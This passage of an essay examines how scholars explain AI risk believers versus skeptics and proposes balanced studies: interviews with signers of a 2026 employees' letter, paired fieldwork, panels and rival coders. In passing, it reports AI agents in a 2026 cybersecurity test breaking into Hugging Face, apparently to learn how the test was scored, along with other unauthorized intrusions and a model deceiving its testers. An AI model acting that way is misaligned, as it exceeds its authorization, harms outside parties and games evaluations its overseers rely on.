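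Research on laetrile, an alternative cancer treatment, supports this view. Two sociologists, Petersen and Markle, studied both its supporters and its orthodox opponents and called their approach symmetrical. According to Scott and colleagues, they nevertheless explained the two sides differently, emphasizing the "political" tactics of the supporters and the "scientific" tactics of the opponents. The American Cancer Society then drew on their account of the supporters for its list of unproven treatments.

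In writing on AI, an author's stance also seems able to produce unequal explanations without unequal study. Scholars have paid little attention to AI risk skeptics as such, but Roman Yampolskiy still defined nearly every type of skeptic by error or bias, without needing a large literature on their friends and funders.

Field's survey of AI experts is more careful than the fluoridation research but resembles it in some ways. Field based the test of familiarity with AI safety on reviews of the safety literature, and suggested that some skepticism comes from not knowing that literature. The test is fairer than the 1977 one because it measured whether people knew certain terms, not whether they agreed with one side, and included terms from machine learning. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives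 for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea the term names. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something like the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term.

Field's recommendation also resembles one from fluoridation research. A researcher who learned that 15% of dental students thought fluoridated water could cause allergic reactions suggested that dental schools might need to teach more about fluoride's other effects. Field recommends that people who want to communicate AI safety effectively start by explaining its basic concepts. When the experts' opinions hardly changed after they read about the danger, Field suggested that they might be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs. One participant, however, complained about the reading itself: "There is no evidence,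 just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Researchers' stance toward the groups they study can therefore produce unequal explanations even when both groups get equal attention. Unequal attention makes the imbalance harder to correct, because a reader who doubts a hostile account of a group needs other studies to compare it with.

### When close study helps the people studied

Close study can make people look biased, but it can also show that they have reasons for their views. Richards worried about exposing Pauling and Cameron, but they called one of her papers scholarly and objective, and their institute came to regard her as the dispute's "official unbiased historian". People nobody has interviewed are easier to dismiss as greedy or ignorant because they have had no chance to answer.

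Climate research provides a more systematic example. In *Climate stories*, Sharman and Howarth (2015) asked the same questions in interviews of about an hour with 11 British climate scientists and 11 "sceptical voices", such as bloggers and people newspapers often described as skeptics. The skeptics saw themselves as independent investigators, and one denied being motivated by "a thick brown envelope from the oil industry". Most opposed the government's emissions policies, nearly always because of the cost, and some said the poor would suffer most. They disagreed about how certain the science was. Seven denied that their values affected their opinions, but another admitted to being more interested in findings that made the problem look smaller.

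The scientists also mentioned social influences. Some traced their interest to a childhood outdoors, and one to a talk at primary school. Others had needed a job after finishing a doctorate. If Sharman and Howarth had interviewed only the skeptics, readers would have learned about the values and interests of just one side.

People rarely tell an interviewer that money motivates them, so the skeptics' denials don't prove much about their motives. Sharman and Howarth also wanted to know why people took part in the public debate, which is a different question from why they held their views. But they recorded what the skeptics objected to, and a reader can judge objections about cost without knowing who paid the skeptics.

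Suppose each side in the numerical example also has six reasons worth recording. If each study is as likely to find a reason as a social cause, ten studies will find 5.4 of each and one study will find 1.2 of each. The closely studied side looks both more influenced and more thoughtful. But if the ten studies trace intellectual origins and funding, and each has only a 5% chance of finding any given reason, they will find 5.4 causes and 2.4 reasons. Whether attention helps or harms a group depends largely on what researchers look for.

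Explanations of AI risk believers also depend on how scholars study them. The history of TESCREAL mainly covers believers' intellectual ancestors and backers, while *Big Picture AI Safety* reports believers' own reasons for their views. Few scholars have asked executives for their reasons.

### The comparison with climate change

Scholars have intensively studied people who deny climate change, and many would defend that attention. *Climate and environmental science denial* (Björnberg, Karlsson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 161 articles on the subject from a 25-year period. More than 100 scholars contributed to the Climate Social Science Network's *Climate Obstruction*, a book about who blocks climate policy and how. These scholars correctly treat human-caused climate change as an established fact.

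Such unequal attention has two good justifications. Industries that obstruct climate policy affect everyone, so it is important to know how they do it. And if the evidence clearly favors one side, it largely explains why informed people agree with that side, so the more puzzling question is why others reject the evidence.

But the second justification covers fewer people than it seems to. A writer for LSE describes an experiment in which people rated newspaper editorials about climate change. Both skeptics and non-skeptics gave higher ratings to editorials that matched what they already believed. The writer says the critical difference was that the non-skeptics had the evidence on their side, and attributes denial to social views and cultural beliefs. The non-skeptics are right, but that doesn't explain how they came to their view. Many people who accept climate science have never read any.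 They trust scientists, teachers or friends who accept it, which is sensible but is also a social cause of their belief.

One-sided study can also encourage people to treat everyone on the other side alike. In *Climate friction*, Lucas (2021) argues that those who communicate about climate change often treat lack of concern as a single, unhealthy attitude and fail to listen to the people who have it, which may provoke the resistance they want to overcome. Lucas collected stories from people who describe themselves as unconcerned. Such stories can be useful even to people who accept climate science, and they could make campaigns more effective.

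Field compares AI to climate change, writing that skepticism about climate science delayed action and that skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. The comparison doesn't justify studying only AI risk skeptics. Climate scientists agree about the main cause of warming because several lines of evidence point to it, whereas AI researchers remain divided about the chance of a catastrophe. An AI risk skeptic could just as easily compare believers to the fringe of a scientific field, and both comparisons assume that we already know who is right.

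Another objection to equal treatment is that it makes bad science look respectable. Demeritt (2006) notes that global warming got caught up in academic arguments about whether science is a social construction, despite a robust scientific consensus. Lynch (2020), in *We Have Never Been Anti-Science*, discusses the charge that science studies became hostile to science, particularly by treating the sides of scientific controversies symmetrically.

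The charge has some basis. In the early 1990s, the American sociologist Frederick Buttel and several coauthors asked why so many people had come to accept global warming. Their answers included the decline of the traditional working class, which left a gap that green politics filled, and the appeal of a single cause that could unite the environmental movement's many goals. They thought the consensus was stronger than the data justified and did not consider that the evidence might have persuaded people. In 1993, Buttel wrote that global environmental change was mainly a biophysical reality. Their mistake was leaving out the evidence, one of the most important causes of the belief, rather than looking for social causes. A researcher can follow Bloor's rule without making this mistake, because the rule allows for non-social causes.

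### Causes that are also reasons

Philosophers have long taught that it is a mistake, called the genetic fallacy, to reject a belief just because of where it came from. An example from White (2010), *You just believe that because*, helps explain why. White believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief, but it is also a good reason for it. If White believed the baby was a boy only because he had hoped for one, the hope would cause the belief without being a reason for it.

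The same cause can therefore look different depending on how much of it a researcher reports. Suppose an engineer starts to worry about AI after a friend shows her an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. A sociologist who mentions only the friend makes her worry look like the result of social influence, while one who mentions only the experiment makes it look like the result of pure reasoning. Both the friend and the experiment influenced her, and if the experiment was sound, it gave her a good reason to worry no matter who showed it to her.

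Showing that someone would have believed otherwise among different people also isn't enough to discredit the belief. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* compares two cases. People raised by flat-earthers would think the earth was flat, but this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. A person raised as a Mormon, however, might reasonably be troubled to realize that they would have had a different religion if they had grown up elsewhere. One difference is that we have plenty of evidence about the earth's shape that doesn't depend on our upbringing.

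The origins of a belief matter more when such evidence is lacking. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) makes this argument about religion. Some scientists explain belief in gods as a by-product of a tendency to see agents where there are none. This explanation would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but otherwise it should make us less confident in that belief.

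AI risk falls somewhere in between. Researchers can test existing AI systems, but nobody can yet observe the behavior of much more capable ones. People must therefore rely partly on experts' judgment, and it is reasonable to ask what has influenced it. But this reliance also makes the attention gap more harmful, because readers who can't check the claims themselves and know about the influences on only one side will discount only that side's judgment. A debunking explanation of believers should count for little until somebody has looked equally hard for influences on skeptics.

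Not all influences on a belief should count equally. A useful test is whether the influence would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. A well-designed experiment usually would not, but a salary might, whether it comes from a safety organization or an AI company.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a good example of evidence that can change beliefs. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. In September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during tests. Someone who became more worried that summer had a reason that did not depend on who their friends were.

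The incidents don't settle the dispute. A believer can point out that the agents did something their developers had not authorized, and a skeptic can reply that looking for a scoring method is far from taking over the world. But a study that explained changes of opinion in 2026 only by funding and social pressure would omit an obvious cause, as Buttel and his coauthors did.

The company heads' endorsement of slower development that September also made concern more respectable, so it would be equally wrong to attribute every change to the incidents. In the survey reported in November, some of the researchers who favored slowing or stopping the most advanced work may have been responding to the break-ins and others to their bosses. Distinguishing the two influences would require more detailed questions.

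### Where this has happened with AI

Researchers have clearly identified social influences on AI risk believers, such as the safety community's career advice, prizes and wealthy backers, though they have not shown how much these influences changed what particular people believe.

Only brief reports describe similar pressure on unconcerned researchers, such as that the word "doomer" carries a stigma in Silicon Valley and that in universities, talk of an intelligence explosion does too.

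The last step is the least certain. No published experiment appears to test whether people who read about the influences on believers then assume that unconcerned researchers have none. Readers might instead reason that if one group of scientists is open to social pressure, other scientists are too. They may also bring their own suspicions, especially about people who make money from AI.

The simple account fits executives, accelerationists and Yampolskiy's skeptics poorly, because writers have readily explained their views by interests, ideology or error without studying them closely. It best fits ordinary unconcerned researchers, whom surveys report as part of a percentage, with no details about their supervisors, salaries or friends. Readers may plausibly take these researchers' opinions for purely technical judgments. They may be right, but the surveys are weak evidence for this because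 most of them didn't cover other possible influences.

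## Studies that would correct the imbalance

To find out whether social influences affect unconcerned researchers as much as worried ones, someone would have to ask both groups about their employers, teachers and friends. Nobody appears to have done a large study of this kind for AI. But several researchers have used the same method to study opposing sides of a dispute, and their results and mistakes show what a better study would need.

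### Studies that already compare opposing sides

In a 1993 book, the anthropologist David Hess compared three American groups that disagreed about the paranormal: New Agers, skeptics, and parapsychologists, who try to study the paranormal scientifically. According to the bookseller Powell's, Hess set aside the question of who was right and examined each group's ideas of knowledge, science and religion, and what it said about the other two.

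The New Agers, parapsychologists and skeptics had a lot in common. *Science in the New Age* (2019), a review named after the book, reports that all three described themselves in heroic and apocalyptic terms, and that each thought it was defending society against the others. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, found it fascinating that parapsychologists played "more-scientific-than-thou" with New Agers while skeptics did the same to parapsychologists.

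Hess found apocalyptic language among both New Agers and skeptics, so it cannot explain why only the New Agers believed in the paranormal. Studying the New Agers alone might have made the language seem peculiar to them. Thelot's essay on the AI apocalypse lacks this check because Thelot looks for the pattern only in warnings about AI. But comparing how groups talk doesn't show what evidence their members had seen or how they weighed it, so a study of AI risk should examine that as well.

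The closest thing to such a study is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. For eight weeks they debated online and on video calls, summarized each other's views, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030.

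The skeptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, not the debate. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

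Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which is some of the best evidence that both sides rely on people they trust. One concerned participant, who put the risk at 30%, would have lowered it to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. One skeptic would not have changed their estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat their peers' opinions as a sign of new information rather than simply conforming, but they leave separating the two to future work.

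The collaboration did not treat the groups quite equally. The organizers asked the skeptics to prepare by reading arguments for AI risk recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and suggested concerned participants. The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Only two skeptics were domain experts, so differences between the groups may reflect their occupations. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the skeptics met more deadlines and may be more conscientious. Another possible explanation is that superforecasters are used to deadlines for forecasts.

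The researchers later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The 2022 forecasting tournament from which the skeptics came has also had a follow-up. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that by September 2025, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that happened.

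Researchers can compare believers' and skeptics' arguments without either group's cooperation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, but disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, such as whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

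The method lets LeCun and Yampolskiy each make their case at length, whereas Yampolskiy's own catalogs did not give LeCun that space. But podcast guests are not typical researchers, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why people argue as they do, so their study would complement interviews about influences but couldn't replace them.

A third approach, controversy mapping, charts who is arguing about what without first deciding who is right. Between 2021 and 2023, the sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues asked experts on AI and society in Britain, France, Germany and Canada to name the most important controversies about AI from 2012 to 2022, including overlooked ones. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultation. *Shifting AI controversies* (Shaping AI, 2023) lists controversies identified in Britain, including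 facial recognition in schools and policing, and structural problems such as a lack of transparency.

This approach is good at finding neglected complaints but poor at finding people who have none, because a researcher who thinks AI is going well has no controversy to nominate. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* similarly criticizes such consultations for tying legitimate participation to voicing a critique. The results also depend on the source. In *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, Munk and colleagues (2024) examined the scientific literature instead and found that algorithms are rarely blamed for problems there. Their article is part of a journal issue on AI controversies introduced by Marres and three colleagues (Human-IST, *Big Data & Society*, 2025).

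### Interviews with signers and non-signers

The July 2026 employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", makes a fairer interview study possible than the 2023 pause letter did, because many of its signatories work alongside people who didn't sign. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on July 28, the day it appeared. The list had 1,134 entries, 867 of them with names, and most entries came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62).

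As with the pause letter, whether someone signed this letter is a poor guide to what they believe. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. Many of the others may never have seen the letter.

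Researchers should record both whether people signed and how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could draw named signatories at random and match each with a colleague who has a similar job, seniority and length of service but isn't on the list. A few of these colleagues will have signed anonymously, but the 267 anonymous signatures amount to only about 1% of the companies' staff.

The interviewers would ask everyone the same questions:

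- How likely is an AI catastrophe, and when did your opinion last change?
- What evidence or argument has affected you most, and what did you do to check it?
- Whose opinion on this has changed yours?
- How many of the ten colleagues you talk to most are worried?
- What would happen at work if you argued for the opposite view?
- What would change your mind?
- Did you sign the letter, and did anyone encourage or discourage you?

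The question about the letter would come last so that it can't influence how the interviewer asks the others. An assistant would then remove names, employers and statements of position from the transcripts, and coders would mark whether each person reported being influenced by a colleague. Some answers will still reveal the person's position, so the coders should also guess it. If they are right much more than half the time, the researchers should report that the masking failed.

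Suppose 50% of signatories and 30% of non-signatories cite a colleague's influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs n people in each group, where

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7))² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93.

The 0.4 is the average of the two percentages, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the chance of detection. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would require about 388 people per group. If coders misjudged one answer in ten in each direction, true figures of 50% and 30% would appear as 50% and 34%, and the study would need about 149 people per group.

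This is feasible. Struckman and Kupiec got about one interview for every seven emails they sent. At that rate, 93 interviews would take about 630 invitations, and there are more named signatories than that. Non-signatories would probably respond less often, but there are far more of them.

The study could refute the idea that worried employees got their fear from colleagues while unworried ones judged for themselves. If both groups cited colleagues equally often, that would rule out a large difference but not a small one, because the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. People don't always know who influenced them, but answers to the question about ten colleagues would still show whether unworried people mostly talk to other unworried people.

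Employers may also have influenced who signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman saying that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some of their employees may have signed partly because their bosses approved. Meta's chief scientist signed, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The researchers should compare signatories and non-signatories within each company before combining the results. They could also compare early signatories with those who joined after the list became public, because the latecomers had seen which of their colleagues had already signed. Willison reports 1,324 signatories by early August.

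People who find the subject silly and people who fear their employers would be the most likely to refuse an interview. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to The Hill. Engineers who aren't worried may have signed the same kind of agreement. For each company and each group, the researchers should publish how many people they invited, how many did not reply, how many declined and why. They should also put a single question to everyone who declines, asking how worried they are about AI, so that readers can see whether the refusals came mostly from one side.

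### Paired fieldwork

Interviews depend on what people remember and will admit, but an ethnographer can see what happens when someone at work says that AI might kill everyone. Colleagues might argue, produce evidence, make a joke or change the subject. Two ethnographers could compare these reactions by spending a year in two workplaces, a safety organization and either an investment firm or a team that builds AI products.

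Two ethnographers, one worried about AI and the other not, could study a safety organization and an investment firm, with one starting at each. They would swap workplaces after six months, so that a difference between the ethnographers would not be mistaken for a difference between the workplaces. Both would record each mention of AI's dangers or benefits, who raised it, how others responded, and what happened to people who disagreed with the group. They would also watch how each workplace hires, since a safety organization might prefer applicants who are already worried and an investment firm might prefer enthusiasts.

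This design could refute the idea that safety organizations discourage dissent while investors and engineers consider each argument on its merits. It could also refute the reverse, which believers may find easier to accept. If newcomers in both places learned from jokes and silences which opinions were respectable, social pressure alone could not explain why one group is worried and the other is not. But two workplaces can't show how common such pressure is. A second pair would help, and if it were a safety team and a product team at the same company, it would be easier to separate the effect of the work from the effect of the employer.

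The investment firm would probably be the first to refuse, because visitors might learn about confidential deals. A safety organization might refuse too if its staff had read earlier studies that portrayed people like them as a cult or a conspiracy. Martin and colleagues list "the impact of prior researchers" among the reasons a plan to interview both sides may fail.

To keep refusals from distorting the comparison, the researchers should publish in advance a list of organizations of each kind and approach them in order. They should offer every organization the same terms, including the right to correct factual errors but not to veto conclusions. Their report should state how many organizations of each kind refused and what conditions they demanded. If the investment firm allowed interviews but no observation of meetings, the main comparison should use only interviews from both sites, because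 readers would otherwise learn about awkward moments at the safety organization but only official opinions at the firm. Observations from the safety organization's meetings could go in a separate article.

### Following people who change their minds

An engineer may become worried about AI because of worried friends, or make those friends after becoming worried. A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show which came first, but a single interview cannot. Researchers could recruit 2,000 people from AI companies, universities and investment firms and survey them every three months for two years. Each time, participants would estimate the chance of catastrophe and report any new jobs, close colleagues, reading or experiences with AI systems. They would interview anyone whose opinion changed substantially in either direction within two weeks, while the person could still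 recall the reasons clearly.

The researchers would have to decide what counts as a substantial change, and a careless choice would favor one side. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate fell by 5 percentage points and the skeptics' rose by 0.02 points. By that measure, the concerned group moved 250 times as far. But the odds implied by the concerned group's estimate fell by a quarter and those implied by the skeptics' rose by a fifth, so the groups look about equally stubborn. A better rule would count a change of mind whenever someone's odds at least tripled or fell to a third or less. A move from 0.1% to 0.3% would qualify, as would one from 5% to about 14%.

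Some apparent changes will be noise. A person who gives an unusually high number one month will tend to give a more ordinary one the next, even if their view hasn't changed. This makes worried people seem to calm down and unworried people to grow anxious. The researchers should therefore take two readings at the start and count only changes that last until the following round. If one participant in twenty made a lasting change each year, the panel would provide about 200 cases in two years, not accounting for dropouts. Frequent questions might also make people think more about AI risk, so a comparison group should answer only at the beginning and end.

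The panel could refute the claim that people become worried mainly by joining a worried community, if most of those who became worried did so before they changed jobs or friends. It could also refute the claim that people who stop worrying have simply looked at the evidence, if their risk estimates usually fell after they took jobs at AI companies. A dramatic incident midway through the study would be especially useful, because the researchers would already have recorded everyone's opinion beforehand.

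In a small, inexpensive version, Rosenberg and colleagues could contact their 22 participants again and ask how the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face affected their views. No such follow-up appears to exist. The original study reported that the skeptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. They typically said that their risk estimate would rise from around 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The break-in fell short of that, but it was a real demonstration of AI agents attacking an outside company.

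Dropouts would be a bigger problem than initial refusals. People who aren't worried may get bored with the questions, and people whose opinions have moved away from their employer's may fear exposure. The researchers should report dropouts in every round by starting opinion, by type of employer and by whether the person's last answer had changed. If many people left just after they started or stopped worrying, the remaining cases would be misleading about why people change their minds.

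### A literature count with rival coders

Researchers who repeat the earlier tally of 23 studies more rigorously should preregister it by publishing their search terms, coding rules and predictions before they start. They should search by occupation, such as "machine learning researchers" or "technology investors", as well as by opinion, to avoid missing studies of AI researchers who are unconcerned about the risk. They should also report separate totals for journal articles and for a wider collection that includes theses, preprints and institutes' reports, since the choice of which to count could change the result.

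The coders should include equal numbers of AI risk believers, AI risk skeptics and present-harms critics. One coder from each camp would judge each study's stance, working separately from the others. To check for favoritism, the organizers could first show the coders passages with neutral labels in place of the groups' names. A coder who finds a sentence neutral when it describes "group A" but hostile when it describes effective altruists is reacting to the group's name as well as the wording. The published results should show how the camps' ratings differ, not just the average.

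Psychologists have already used a similar arrangement to study the touchy question of whether political ideology is related to how well people update their beliefs in response to evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested competing hypotheses in two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. Scholars of AI risk could likewise agree beforehand on what each camp expects and what result would count against it.

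The count could refute the claim that scholars study believers more than any other group, or the claim that they are especially hostile to believers. It could also overturn the earlier tally's finding that executives and accelerationists get the harshest treatment. It would not show why any scholar chose a subject or took a particular tone.

This is the easiest of the four studies to start, because most of the publications are available and their authors don't have to cooperate. Potential coders are the people most likely to refuse. A present-harms critic may think the project gives talk of extinction undeserved respect, and a skeptic may think it a waste of time. The organizers should report how many people they invited from each camp and how many declined. If a whole camp refuses, they should publish the count as the work of the remaining camps rather than ask someone else to imitate the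 missing camp's judgments.

### False balance and unequal power

A common objection to such studies is that they create false balance, making a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. This is a real danger, particularly in press coverage. A study with 93 signatories and 93 non-signatories could suggest that AI companies' employees are evenly divided, when about 4% had signed. Weighting the results by each group's share of the staff corrects this. If 50% of signatories and 30% of non-signatories cited a colleague's influence, the figure for the whole staff would be 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 30%, or about 31%, rather than the sample's 40%. The article should put the weighted figure and the actual share of signatories in its summary.

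The objection is stronger against studies that set the evidence aside, as Hess's does. The interviews proposed above would cover what evidence people have seen and how they checked it, so the results might make the sides look less balanced than they do now.

Studying both sides equally may still help the less credible one, as earlier controversies suggest. Researchers should admit this, but it is a poor reason to study only one side of a question that experts have not settled.

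Others are right to object that powerful people deserve more scrutiny than everyone else, but more scrutiny doesn't require a different standard of explanation. A scholar can spend five years on a chief executive and one afternoon on a graduate student and still ask of both what evidence persuaded them and what they stand to gain.

Power also can't explain every signature. The Next Web reports that "Pacing the Frontier" met the familiar charge that big AI companies use safety letters to keep out competitors, and calls the charge unproven. That motive could explain why a company endorses a letter, but not easily why one engineer signed and a colleague with the same job and the same shares did not. A study of only the powerful signatories would miss the reason, because researchers would have to interview the colleague to find it.
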